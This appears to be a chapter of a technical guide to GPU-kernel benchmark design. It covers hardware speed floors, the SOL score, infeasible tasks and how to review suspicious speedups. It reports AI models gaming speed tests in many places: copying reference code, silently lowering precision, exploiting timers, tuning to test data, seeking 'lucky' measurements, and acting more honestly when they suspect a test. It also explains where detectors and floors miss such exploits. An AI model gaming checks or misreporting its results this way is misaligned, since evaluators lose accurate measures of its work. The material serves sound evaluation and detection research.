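Calculating the fastest possible time by hand is practical for one multiplication but slow for hundreds of tasks. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested the obvious shortcuts on 270 KernelBench tasks. Two common tools for counting operations covered 75% and 84% of the tasks, and neither counts memory traffic. When asked directly for the fastest possible time, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 83% of all tasks but on only 19 of the 50 in Level 3. Twenty of its 46 wrong answers were off by more than a factor of ten.

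SOLAR, NVIDIA's tool for calculating floors, uses a language model only to translate the program, because a computer can test a translation by running it. It has three stages:

1. **Translate the program.** A language model rewrites the PyTorch code as simple loops in a restricted form of Python. SOLAR runs both versions and compares their outputs. If they differ, the model receives the error and tries again.
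2. **Extract the calculations.** Ordinary code, with no language model, converts each loop into a notation called einsum, which names the dimensions of every array. For example, BMK,KN→BMN describes a matrix multiplication. K is missing from the output, so the operation sums over it. Multiplying the sizes of B, M, N and K gives the number of multiply-and-add steps, each of which counts as two operations. The array sizes give the number of bytes.
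3. **Apply the formula.** SOLAR divides the totals by the chip's peak rates and takes the larger time.

Lin and colleagues used an earlier version of SOLAR for SOL-ExecBench. It recorded the operations in a PyTorch program as the program ran, then looked each one up in a table of known conversions. A language model wrote a conversion only when the table had none, and SOLAR tested the result against the original operation. Both versions can accept a wrong translation if the test inputs don't expose the error, a weakness they share with the correctness gate.

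In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a program multiplies an array by one matrix, adds a constant to each column and multiplies the result by a second matrix. This takes 83.9 million operations. If the two multiplications run as separate kernels, the first writes its result to main memory and the second reads it back, and total memory traffic is 2.03 MB. A merged kernel can keep that result on the chip, which cuts the traffic to 0.99 MB. On an H100 PCIe, this lowers the fastest possible time from 1.00 to 0.82 microseconds, which is now limited by calculation speed instead of memory bandwidth.

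SOLAR can therefore give several floors for one task. The table shows the average headroom between PyTorch's default mode and each floor on KernelBench's chained operations (Level 2).

| Floor | Assumption | Average headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Every operation reads from and writes to main memory | 5.1× |
| Merged, limited cache | Operations share data on the chip, but only as much as fits | 10.5× |
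| Merged, unlimited cache | The kernel reads each input once and writes each output once | 21.6× |

The separate floor is useful for finding out how much merging could save, but a candidate that merges operations can run faster than it. If a task's separate floor allows a 5× speedup and a legitimate merged kernel reaches 8×, a harness that used this floor would wrongly flag the kernel as cheating. To check whether a time is possible, the designer should use the merged floor with unlimited cache.

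### The SOL score

Lin and colleagues turn the floor into a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}}{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}}$$

Here $T_k$ is the candidate's time, $T_b$ is the baseline's time and $T_{\text{SOL}}$ is the floor. A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the floor scores 1. Suppose the floor is 50 and the baseline is 100. A candidate that takes 75 has closed half the gap and scores 1/(1 + 25/50), or 0.67. The same reduction in time raises the score more near the floor: improving from 100 to 90 adds 0.06, while improving from 60 to 50 adds 0.17.

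The programs that NVIDIA's own agents wrote for SOL-ExecBench had a median score of 0.732 with the PyTorch reference as the baseline, which means the typical program closed about 63% of the gap between the reference and the fastest time the hardware allows. Lin and colleagues then made these programs the baselines for future entries, so an identical program submitted later would score 0.5.

Speedup alone says little about how close a program is to the floor. Across the benchmark's workloads, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between speedup over PyTorch and remaining distance from the floor (r = 0.10, on logarithmic scales). The reason is that the two numbers multiply to give the headroom, which varies greatly between tasks:

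$$\frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{T_k} \times \frac{T_k}{T_{\text{SOL}}} = \frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{T_{\text{SOL}}}$$

Two programs can both achieve a 10× speedup even though one takes 1.2× the fastest time the hardware allows and the other takes 20×. This happens when the largest possible speedup is 12× on the first program's task and 200× on the second's.

The SOL score only partly solves this problem. Suppose the floor is 10, the reference takes 256 and the candidate takes 100. The candidate scores 0.73, the same as NVIDIA's median, although it takes ten times as long as the floor. Gaps this large seem common. When Huang and colleagues compared the best times on SOL-ExecBench with the floors, the average gap ranged from 10.2× to 35.8× across the four task categories. A high score therefore shows that a program is near the hardware limit only if the reference was fairly close to it.

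Lin and colleagues defend the score by showing that it correlates at 0.98 with the share of the gap that each program closed. This is weak evidence, because with the reference as the baseline the score is exactly 1/(2 − share), so a high correlation was inevitable. They also report that some programs with a 3× speedup closed less than 20% of the gap, which is impossible under their definitions. A 3× speedup removes two-thirds of the reference's time, and the gap cannot be longer than the reference's full time, so these programs must have closed at least two-thirds of the gap.

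The score becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the floor. The table compares two candidates whose times differ by about 4%, which could be timing noise.

| Floor | Baseline | Score for a time of 51 | Score for a time of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 52 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

With the slower baseline, the two scores are nearly the same. With the faster baseline, the first candidate appears much better than the baseline and the second much worse. A small error in the floor can also change the scores a lot. If the true floor is 51 instead of 50, the first candidate's score rises from 0.67 to 1. Lin and colleagues stop accepting entries for a task once its baseline nears the floor. Until then, the designer should publish the times beside the scores.

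### Atrex-Bench's ceilings

A simpler score divides the floor by the candidate's time. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in Atrex-Bench, which has 30 operations in 440 input sizes taken from Alibaba's AI services. A kernel that takes ten times as long as the floor scores 0.1. The score doesn't use a baseline, so a candidate can't raise it by slowing a baseline down.

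For each release, the team fixes the chip's peak rates, with a separate compute rate for each number format. It then uses the reference program to calculate a minimum running time, or floor, for every input size, and applies the same floors to all candidates. If the floor came from the candidate's own memory traffic, a kernel that read its data twice would move more bytes, which would raise its floor and improve its score. *CUDABench* (2026) also scores kernels against the roofline, because running times depend on the hardware and on what else the system is doing.

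Atrex-Bench hides its floors from the models during the test, so a model cannot read them from the answer file. However, anyone who knows the chip can calculate them. A candidate that can falsify its own time could choose one just above the floor.

The overall score weights each operation by its share of Alibaba's GPU time, and five operations account for about 64% of the weight. In July 2026, the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.107, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 0.059. The scores are low partly because the test required the models to write in FlyDSL, a programming language that barely appears in their training data. Opus 4.7 typically reached 21% of the limit on operations that mostly move data but only 0.9% on those that mostly calculate.

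Low scores don't always mean that faster kernels are possible. For one attention operation, an agent in a more elaborate optimisation system wrote a kernel that took about 18 microseconds, slightly less than the hand-tuned kernel Alibaba already used. It scored 0.0035 because the floor was only 0.06 microseconds. For an operation this small, launching the kernel takes far longer than the calculation.

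### When the floor is wrong

A floor that is too high leads the harness to reject honest candidates. A floor that is too low lets false times pass.

| Cause | Effect on the floor | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Data are already in the cache | Too high | Clear the cache before each run |
| The values have a useful structure | Too high | Recount the work, or change the inputs |
| The candidate may use lower precision | Too high | Use the fastest format the task permits |
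| A cheaper algorithm exists | Too high | Recount the operations for that algorithm |
| Launching the kernel takes most of the time | Too low | Use longer workloads |
| The chip reaches its power or heat limit | Too low | Use the clock speed recorded during the run |
| The kernel must read some data more than once | Too low | Score against the limited-cache floor |

Even if a benchmark clears the cache before a run, a small output may still be in the cache when the clock stops, before the chip has written it to main memory. For tasks with small arrays, a strict lower bound on the runtime should therefore count only the bytes the kernel reads.

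SOLAR uses the sizes of arrays but not their values, so it misses shortcuts that the values allow. If one of the two 4096×4096 matrices is diagonal, the kernel only has to scale each row of the other. It moves 67 MB and does very little arithmetic, which lowers the floor from 0.139 to 0.020 milliseconds, so a time of 0.05 milliseconds would be reasonable.

Hari and colleagues found a more extreme case in KernelBench. The task multiplies two matrices, keeps the largest value in each row and subtracts the row's average. Each row has only one value left by then, so the average equals that value and the result is always zero, which the final operation leaves unchanged. A kernel that skips the multiplication and writes zeros is correct for all ordinary inputs, and it can easily beat a floor that includes the multiplication. No change to the inputs would have fixed this, because the fault was in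 the task. Models often found the shortcut, and the team dropped the task.

The compute floor can depend on precision, because an H100 multiplies matrices about twice as fast in FP16 or BF16 as in TF32. If the designer assumes TF32, the floor for the 4096×4096 matrices is 0.278 milliseconds, and an FP16 kernel that takes 0.2 milliseconds will look impossibly fast. Hari and colleagues let their agents reduce precision, so they used TF32 floors to guide the search but FP16 floors to look for cheating.

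### Why operation counts are not lower bounds

The figure of 137 billion operations is for the standard method of multiplying matrices, and other methods need fewer. Strassen's method, from the late 1960s, splits each matrix into quarters and uses seven smaller multiplications instead of eight. One round would cut the compute time in the example from 0.139 to about 0.121 milliseconds, before counting the extra additions. Reaching 0.05 milliseconds would take eight rounds, and the additions alone would probably take longer than the standard method. The original conclusion about that time therefore still holds, but it depends on what is practical as well as on the formula.

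OpenAI's results from late 2026 widen the gap between standard operation counts and true minimums. The standard fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about n log n operations for n samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof that the minimum is about n times the square root of log n in the usual theoretical model. For a million samples, that is roughly 4.5 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors.

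The result for matrix multiplication is more dramatic. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the minimum work grows as N^(9/4), whereas the standard method's work grows as N^3. For N = 4,096, N^(9/4) is 134 million, about a thousandth of the standard count.

These formulas describe how the work grows for very large inputs. They leave out constant factors, which may be so large that the new methods are slower at any input size people use. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, says the first Fourier result, from October, is faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". A designer doesn't need to lower any floors for the new methods yet, but should describe a compute floor as the limit for a stated algorithm.

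The memory part of the floor is more reliable than the arithmetic part, because every algorithm has to read the inputs and write the answer. Memory also often takes longer than arithmetic, in which case it sets the floor. For example, a Fourier transform of a million complex numbers has to move about 17 MB, which takes 5 microseconds on an H100. The standard algorithm's 105 million operations would take only about 2 microseconds even at a twentieth of the chip's BF16 rate, so a method with fewer operations would not lower the floor.

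Publishing both parts is therefore helpful. In the matrix example, a time below 0.030 milliseconds is almost certainly false if the harness has cleared the cache. A time between 0.030 and 0.139 milliseconds could only be real if the candidate used an algorithm that needs less computation or the inputs allowed a shortcut, and a reviewer can check for both.

### How much cheating the floor catches

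Most cheating does not produce an impossibly fast time. Hari and colleagues flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than its FP16 floor, a margin that allowed for timing noise. This check rarely flagged anything, because most of the gamed kernels their other checks caught still ran slower than the floor. In one set of runs with GPT-5.2, leaving out all the checks would have raised the average speedup from 2.85× to 5.34×.

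On 59 KernelBench tasks in the same study, the FP16 floors allowed an average speedup of 7.46× over PyTorch. The fastest honest kernels from all the experiments averaged 3.91×, so they took about 1.9 times as long as the floor. A kernel that skipped half the work these kernels do could finish only 5% below the floor, which is within the margin.

The floor is even less useful for very short kernels. On the Alibaba attention operation, a fake kernel that returned after 1 microsecond would appear 18 times as fast as the real one and still take 16 times as long as the floor.

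A stricter floor, which allows for limited cache, would catch more gamed results. On KernelBench's single operations, it reduces the average headroom from 4.3× to 1.9×. But it depends on a model of the chip's cache, and any mistake in that model could make a legitimate kernel look impossibly fast. The limited-cache floor is therefore better for choosing which results to inspect than for rejecting them automatically. The Scaling Intelligence Lab also advises inspecting any kernel that runs almost exactly at the floor, since even well-optimised kernels usually take longer.

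### Auditing a time below the floor

Either the candidate or the floor can be at fault, so the reviewer should check both:

1. **Recalculate the floor** for the exact chip, clock speed and number format.
2. **Time the candidate again** in a new process, with new inputs and a cleared cache.
3. **Profile it,** and compare its operations and memory traffic with the counts used for the floor.
4. **Explain any missing work.** Look for structure in the inputs, a cheaper algorithm or a skipped step, and test the candidate on inputs without that structure.
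5. **Correct the floor** if the candidate is honest.

The harness should withhold the score until the audit is over. Capping the score at 1 would give a false time the maximum score, and the SOL formula fails for times below the floor. With a floor of 50 and a baseline of 52, a time of 48 makes the formula divide by zero, and a time of 47 scores −2. Lin and colleagues send such cases for review of both the floor and the candidate, while Yang and colleagues treat any score above 1 as an evaluation error.

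The designer can find some bad floors before release by timing kernels already known to be legitimate. If one of those kernels runs faster than its floor, the floor is wrong. Atrex-Bench makes this check with the kernels in Alibaba's services.

Correcting a floor changes every score calculated from it. If the floor drops from 50 to 40 and the baseline stays at 100, the score of a candidate that takes 75 falls from 0.67 to 0.63, even though its code hasn't changed. Each set of floors therefore needs a version number, just as each baseline does. The designer should also publish the operation counts, byte counts and peak rates behind the floors so that others can check the arithmetic.

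## Recognising and using tasks with no speedup left to find

The headroom is the baseline time divided by the hardware floor, and it is the largest speedup that could be real. On some tasks it is close to 1× because the baseline already runs about as fast as the chip allows. No optimiser can legitimately achieve a meaningful speedup on these tasks, so a benchmark that includes them without identifying them understates what a model can do and rewards any model that fakes a result.

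Adding two arrays is a typical case. Suppose each array holds 2^28 FP32 numbers (about 268 million) and the chip is an H100 SXM5. The kernel reads two arrays and writes a third, at four bytes per number:

$$3 \times 2^{28} \times 4\text{ bytes} = 3.22\text{ GB} \qquad\qquad \frac{3.22\text{ GB}}{3.35\text{ TB/s}} = 0.96\text{ ms}$$

The additions take only a few microseconds, so memory bandwidth sets the minimum runtime. The H100's cache holds about 50 MB, less than 2% of the data, so data left there by an earlier run can barely affect the time. If the reference takes 1.05 milliseconds, it already uses 92% of the peak bandwidth, and the largest possible speedup is 1.05/0.96, or 1.09×. A candidate with a reported speedup of 1.5× would have to finish in 0.70 milliseconds, which would require moving data at 4.6 TB/s, 37% above the memory's peak bandwidth.

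### Sorting tasks by headroom

A designer can screen a whole benchmark this way before release:

1. **Check that the answer depends on the input.** If it doesn't, the floor is meaningless.
2. **Time a strong baseline,** with the compiler and the standard hardware settings on, often enough to know the smallest speedup the benchmark can detect.
3. **Calculate the floor** for the exact chip and the fastest number format the task permits. Use the merged floor with unlimited cache, since a floor that is too high would make a feasible task look infeasible.
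4. **Divide the baseline by the floor,** and compare the result with the smallest detectable speedup and with the task's target.
5. **Try to beat the baseline** with the best optimisers available, and reclassify the task if one of them succeeds.

If the smallest detectable speedup is 1.10× and the target is 1.5×, the tasks fall into three groups:

| Headroom | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
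| Below 1.10× | No measurable speedup exists | Leave the task out of the capability score, or use it to test for gaming |
| 1.10× to 1.5× | The code can improve, but not by enough to reach the target | Lower the target, or use the task to test for gaming |
| Above 1.5× | The floor permits the target, but perhaps nobody can reach it | Look for other evidence |

The array addition belongs in the top row. The 4096×4096 matrix multiplication with a 0.2-millisecond baseline has a headroom of 1.44×, so it belongs in the middle row.

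Most tasks land in the bottom row, where the floor settles very little. Alibaba's hand-tuned attention kernel, for example, takes about 300 times as long as its floor because of launch overhead. To call such a task infeasible, the designer needs evidence from people, profilers and other optimisers:

| Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| A profiler shows memory running at 90% or more of its peak rate | The kernel may be moving more bytes than the task requires |
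| An expert worked on the code for days without a gain | The expert may have missed an idea or stopped early |
| Several strong optimisers settled at the same running time | They may share training data, and so the same blind spot |

All three together are good evidence, but weaker than a memory floor just below the baseline, so the label should include the kind of evidence that supports it.

Many of KernelBench's single operations may already be close to the hardware limit. PyTorch's multi-agent system, *KernelAgent*, beat the default compiler on 65 of the 100 tasks and reached 89% of the hardware limit on an H100. A kernel running at 89% of the limit can be sped up by at most another 1.12×. Screening could sensibly start with the 35 tasks on which KernelAgent did not beat the compiler, although another system might still find a speedup on them.

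### Tasks whose answer is constant or lost in noise

Other tasks allow a huge speedup that is legitimate but meaningless. Their answer is the same for every input, so a kernel can skip the calculation and still be correct.

In 2025, METR removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 tasks with three filters. The first dropped tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors could obscure the answer. The permitted error was also 0.01, so an array of zeros would have passed. The second dropped tasks whose outputs hardly changed when the random inputs did, because a candidate could return a saved answer. The third dropped tasks whose outputs were nearly uniform along one dimension of the array, which makes such tasks unrealistically easy to optimise.

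One of METR's examples takes the average of a softmax. The outputs of a softmax always add up to 1, so the average of *n* outputs is 1/*n* for every input. Another subtracts 2 from each number and then applies ReLU, which gives zero for any number below 2. METR also found loss functions and averages over very large arrays, where random inputs nearly cancel out. It repaired some of these by varying the spread of the inputs or the weights. METR thought many of the removed tasks could be repaired too, and that some it kept were probably still flawed.

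The Scaling Intelligence Lab was more reluctant to remove tasks when it revised KernelBench. It replaced a task only if it could not be repaired, and it kept some that METR had flagged, reasoning that real programs contain the same operations. That is a fair reason to keep an operation in a correctness test but a poor one to keep it in a speed score, because a realistic operation may still have a shortcut that works only on the test data.

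Zhang and colleagues later dropped three of the 100 chained operations because their references always return zero. These were the only tasks in the benchmark whose output stayed constant under all four versions of the hidden inputs. As in the task that Hari and colleagues dropped, each step can look normal even though the result never changes. Both counts, 45 tasks and three, can be right because METR's filters also caught answers that varied too little, and the lab had revised the tasks in between.

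A few dozen such tasks can dominate a score. If an agent found a 10× shortcut on each of the 45 tasks and improved nothing else, its geometric mean would be:

$$10^{45/250} = 1.51\times$$

*Introducing KernelQuest* (2026), from Turing, a company that builds AI benchmarks and training data, cites a correction of this kind. Removing the contaminated tasks from Sakana AI's benchmark robust-kbench lowered the measured speedup from 3.13× to 1.49×.

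To find these tasks automatically, the designer can submit dummy answers to the correctness gate, such as all zeros, the correct answer for a different input, and the correct answer averaged along one dimension. If any passes, the task needs new inputs or a tighter error limit. If a dummy answer still passes, the designer should remove the task. A model that found the shortcut has not gamed the benchmark, so its result should not count towards a rate of gaming.

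### Removing infeasible tasks or keeping them as a test

For a capability score, the designer should exclude infeasible tasks. If 20 of 100 tasks have no measurable speedup left and a model speeds up 72 of the others, it scores 72% even though it solved 90% of the feasible tasks. The 20 infeasible tasks also bias the score slightly upward, because any win recorded on them is false.

Tasks with no speedup left are also useful as a test, because a reviewer knows in advance that any claimed speedup is false, provided the floor is right. The false result may come from gaming, a lucky timing or a fault in the harness, and all three are worth finding. On an ordinary task, the reviewer has to decide whether a surprising speedup is real, and *SpecBench*, for example, needs a second, private evaluation to do so.

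To count as a win, though, a measured speedup has to exceed the smallest detectable speedup. With a threshold of exactly 1×, about half of all unchanged programs would count as wins by chance.

Infeasible tasks are risky as training material. Baronio and colleagues saw frequent gaming when they trained a small model that could rarely write a correct kernel. It copied the reference, or wrapped its own code so that the reference ran whenever that code failed. These hacked kernels were probably the only ones to earn a reward, and the training method compares each attempt with the others in its group. In a group of 16 attempts, a single success sits 3.9 standard deviations above the average, but if nine succeed, each sits only 0.9 above it. A hack therefore influences the model far more when all the honest attempts fail than when many succeed. Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable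 model, but that would not help on a task where no honest attempt can succeed.

### Crediting an accurate report of no improvement

Most timing benchmarks give a model nothing for saying that it found no speedup, so claiming a doubtful one costs it nothing. A designer who wants honest reports has to let the model submit one and has to make it worth points:

| What the model submits | Feasible task | Infeasible-speedup task |
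|---|---|---|
| A speedup that passes every check | 1 | Not possible, so investigate |
| A report of no improvement, with the original code | 0 | 1 |
| A claimed speedup that turns out to be false | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a model has measured a speedup that is 60% likely to be real and 40% likely to be an error on an infeasible task. Claiming the speedup scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, while reporting no improvement scores 0.4. At 80%, claiming scores 0.6 and reporting no improvement scores 0.2. The two options score the same at two-thirds, so a model that maximises its score should claim a speedup only when it is more than two-thirds likely to be real. A larger penalty for false claims would raise this threshold.

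The designer should publish the results for feasible and infeasible tasks separately. A model that always reports no improvement would get full marks on the infeasible tasks and zero on the rest, and a single total would hide this.

*KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) scores kernels that pass a correctness check by the fraction of the chip's peak rate they reach. One task asks for a matrix multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format, but some agents took the easier route of calculating in BF16, which could reach 80% to 90% of the peak without the conversion to FP8. Arledge acknowledges that a model judge catches only some of these hacks. A kernel without a score could be an honest failure or a rejected hack, so a benchmark should publish the reason along with the result.

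### How many tasks the test needs

If a model produces no false wins on *n* infeasible tasks, the highest true rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Infeasible tasks, with no false wins | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A clean result on 40 tasks is therefore compatible with a model that games one task in 14. Two false wins in 40 are compatible with a rate of up to about 15%. The designer needs about 200 tasks per model to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a model that games 10% of tasks from one that games 20%. Ten attempts at each of four tasks can't replace 40 different tasks, because a model that finds a loophole in one attempt will often find it again.

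Timing noise can also make an unchanged program look faster. If each unchanged program has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 40 will cross it. Every apparent win needs a second timing in a new session before anyone calls it gaming.

### Evidence from impossible tasks

The largest body of evidence comes from tasks that are impossible for a different reason: their tests contradict the written instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created these tasks by having a language model alter the tests of ordinary coding tasks. In one task, a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. The models being tested were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the model had cheated. To confirm that tasks based on real software bugs were impossible, the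 team ran both the official fix and the unchanged code against the altered tests, and discarded any test that either one passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks based on real software bugs but only 2.9% of those based on short algorithm problems. The model also had different tools in the two sets, so the gap doesn't come purely from the type of task. The gap shows that a cheating rate depends on both the model and the set-up.

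Small changes to the set-up could greatly change how often models cheated. On another version of the algorithm problems, in which two tests contradict each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change in prompt only lowered its rate on the software bugs from 66% to 54%. Letting the model stop and flag the task for a person lowered that rate further, to 9%, and lowered o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Offering this option is therefore an easy defence against cheating as well as a fair scoring rule, but the results aren't comparable with those from a benchmark that doesn't offer it.

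Anthropic has published results on impossible tasks in the system cards that accompany its models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of gaming:

| Test | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
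| | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model did better on every measure, and Opus 4.6 gamed the interface tasks more often when told not to. These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes a correction to its impossible-task numbers, dated more than three months after publication.

None of these rates applies directly to timing benchmarks. A model can see that tests contradict each other by reading them, but it can discover that a speed target is impossible only by calculating the minimum possible runtime or by failing repeatedly. That could make gaming less common, if the model runs out of time, or more common, if it never realises that it should give up.

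There is little direct evidence from tasks with speed targets. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes one case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its correct solution proved too slow, the model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and submitted a shortcut that worked only for lists of that kind. Researchers saw a pattern of internal activity associated with the concept of desperation rise as the model was failing. When they strengthened that pattern across a set of similar tasks, gaming increased, sometimes with no sign of it in the model's written reasoning. Strengthening a pattern associated with calm reduced gaming.

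More recently, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to speed up a graph-matching program and raised the target so that the model could not reach it easily. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tuned its code to the test set. However, this was a single task, and nobody had shown that the raised target was impossible.

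The Mythos Preview summary also describes a model seeking a lucky measurement, which is the behaviour an infeasible task is meant to reveal. In its notes, the model called one result "same code, lucky measurement" and proposed eight more runs "to get a lucky low". No published study seems to count false wins on speed targets known to be physically impossible, so the rate for current models is unknown.

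### Arguments against infeasible tasks

Shetty and Jain (2025), two of GSO's developers, argue that synthetic tests like *ImpossibleBench* show whether a model exploits a bad specification, which may differ from what it does on real work. On GSO's own tasks, all of which a human expert had already solved, their detector classed 30% of attempts as hacks on average, and 18% of attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) describes an audit that also found shortcuts among extreme speedups on ordinary optimisation tasks.

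A designer doesn't need impossible tasks to find gaming. But the 30% depends on a model judge's opinion of each program, whereas a false win on an infeasible task can be shown by a calculation that anyone can repeat. Infeasible tasks can also test the judge. If it approves programs that "win" on them, its verdicts on the ordinary tasks are too lenient.

A harder problem is that the model may recognise that the task is a test. peralice added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and this comparison comes from one environment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports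 that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can correct for it.

It is fine for a model to work out that a target is impossible, because it needs to do so to report honestly. It is a problem if the model behaves honestly only because it suspects a test of honesty. To make that less likely, the designer can mix infeasible tasks with ordinary ones, word them identically and keep the targets plausible, such as 1.5× rather than 500× for array addition. Running some tasks with and without a line like peralice's would show how much a low rate depends on the model knowing it is being watched.

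An "infeasible" label can also be wrong. *CUDA-L2* describes a system trained with reinforcement learning that beat the best automatically tuned setting of NVIDIA's cuBLASLt library by an average of 11.4% over 1,000 matrix sizes on an A100 GPU. The library contains some of the most heavily tuned matrix multiplication code in existence, so a designer might reasonably have labelled those tasks infeasible because experts were stuck. The benchmark would then have recorded genuine discoveries as cheating. Only tasks with a tight memory floor should therefore carry an automatic penalty. For other tasks, a claimed win should prompt a review of the label as much as the program, and the designer should repeat the screening when stronger optimisers appear.

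Finally, the prompt may provoke the behaviour the benchmark is supposed to measure. In *AI emotions and aligned behavior*, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 83 of 100 attempts at a set of 20 easy programming problems with conflicting tests and an instruction to pass "by any means necessary". A model could reasonably read that instruction as permission to cheat, so the result is weak evidence of how it behaves without one. Infeasible tasks should use the same prompt as the rest of the benchmark, and the designer should publish that prompt with the results.

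### Targets that someone has already reached

KernelQuest, by contrast, uses only targets that are known to be reachable. For each of its 100 Triton tasks, an engineer's kernel had already reached the target speedup through the same harness and on the same type of GPU, an NVIDIA L40S, so hardware limits can't explain a model's failure to reach it. Speedups are measured against the faster of eager PyTorch and its compiler, and the median target is 1.78×. When the team reran the engineers' kernels, all 100 passed, typically beating the target by 7%.

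Reachable targets did not prevent invalid results. Turing ran four AI systems three times on every task, for 1,200 runs in all, of which 387 passed. Another 170 reached the target speedup but failed some other check, so measuring time alone would have given a pass rate of 46% instead of 32%. On one attention task, 11 of 12 runs beat the 1.63× target, but only the slowest of them, at 1.70×, was valid. Most of the others had used lower precision than the task allowed. One replaced the attention calculation with an approximation and had a measured speedup of 27.86×, which was faster than the hardware floor.

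These failures are not all gaming, since a model may lower the precision without realising that the task forbids it. But they support Shetty and Jain's point that an entirely fair target can still lead to invalid solutions. The main drawback of this approach is that an engineer has to solve every task first. A certified target also shows only that a speedup is possible, and the engineer may have missed a much larger one.

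A designer who knows both an expert kernel's running time and the floor can test directly whether impossible targets lead to more gaming. Suppose the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, the expert's kernel takes 5 and the floor is 4. A 2× target is reachable, a 3× target is impossible, and anything between 2× and 2.5× is uncertain. Half of the runs would get the 2× target and half the 3× target, with everything else the same. If gaming is equally common in both halves, Shetty and Jain are right that impossibility adds little. If it is much more common under the 3× target, any benchmark whose targets exceed its headroom causes some of the gaming it reports. KernelQuest already has a certified target for every task and a calculated floor for 97 of them, so it could supply most of what the experiment needs.

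## Reviewing suspicious results and attacking the benchmark before release

No set of automatic checks catches everything, so someone has to review the results that pass. Reading every program closely takes too long for a large benchmark, so the designer runs quick checks on every result and saves the slower ones for results that still look suspicious.

| Check | Cost | What it finds | What it misses |
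|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup threshold | Almost nothing | Implausibly large speedups | False speedups of ordinary size |
| Fixed rules that scan the code | Very little | Known exploits written in a familiar way | New exploits and disguised code |
| Model judge | One or more model calls per program | Shortcuts that depend on what the code means | Faults outside the material it reads |
| Human review | Up to hours per program | Almost anything, given a profiler and enough time | Programs that nobody has time to read |

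### Speedup thresholds

KernelBench prints a warning when a candidate runs more than 10× as fast as the reference, but leaves the score unchanged. The developers added this check as a stopgap until they can calculate the shortest runtime the hardware allows for each task. *Evaluation*, KernelBench's guide to running the benchmark, calls even a speedup above 2× "highly unlikely" because engineers and compilers are already good at this work. That is sound advice for heavily tuned operations, but a much larger speedup can be real when the reference is slow, as with the 88.63× on the diagonal matrix.

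A 10× threshold also misses many exploits. One agent-written entry in a GPU MODE contest exploited the timer that covered 15 calls at once. kernelboard (2026), GPU MODE's contest site, reports that manual profiling found false speedups of 1.70×, 2.52× and 3.88× on three of the four workloads. On the fourth, the program switched to legitimate code because the exploit would have gained nothing. The geometric mean of the four is about 2×, which is enough to win a contest but too small to look absurd.

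The threshold should therefore vary by task. The 4096×4096 matrix multiplication has a headroom of 1.44×, so it needs a threshold below that, while the diagonal matrix task needs a much higher one. The designer can also compare each entry with the next best, which requires neither a baseline nor a floor. This comparison exposed the eigensolver.

KernelBench also includes a set of kernels that use known exploits, which its developers run to confirm that the harness still catches each one. In the first published version, the test for work hidden on another stream passes if the harness flags a speedup above 10×. This confirms that the alarm works, but not that the timer counts the hidden work. A kernel with the same exploit and a false speedup of 3× wouldn't trigger the alarm. A better test would check that the measured time is correct.

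### Rules that scan the code

*Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025) describes the fixed rules that KernelBench adopted in January 2026 to search a program's code for forbidden patterns without running it. The rules look for candidates that pass the work back to PyTorch, fall back on the reference when their own code fails, or lower the precision. The user decides whether each group of rules rejects a program or only prints a warning. Because the rules only match text, they can scan a large collection of old kernels quickly. simonguozirui warns that the list is incomplete and does not replace checks made while the program runs.

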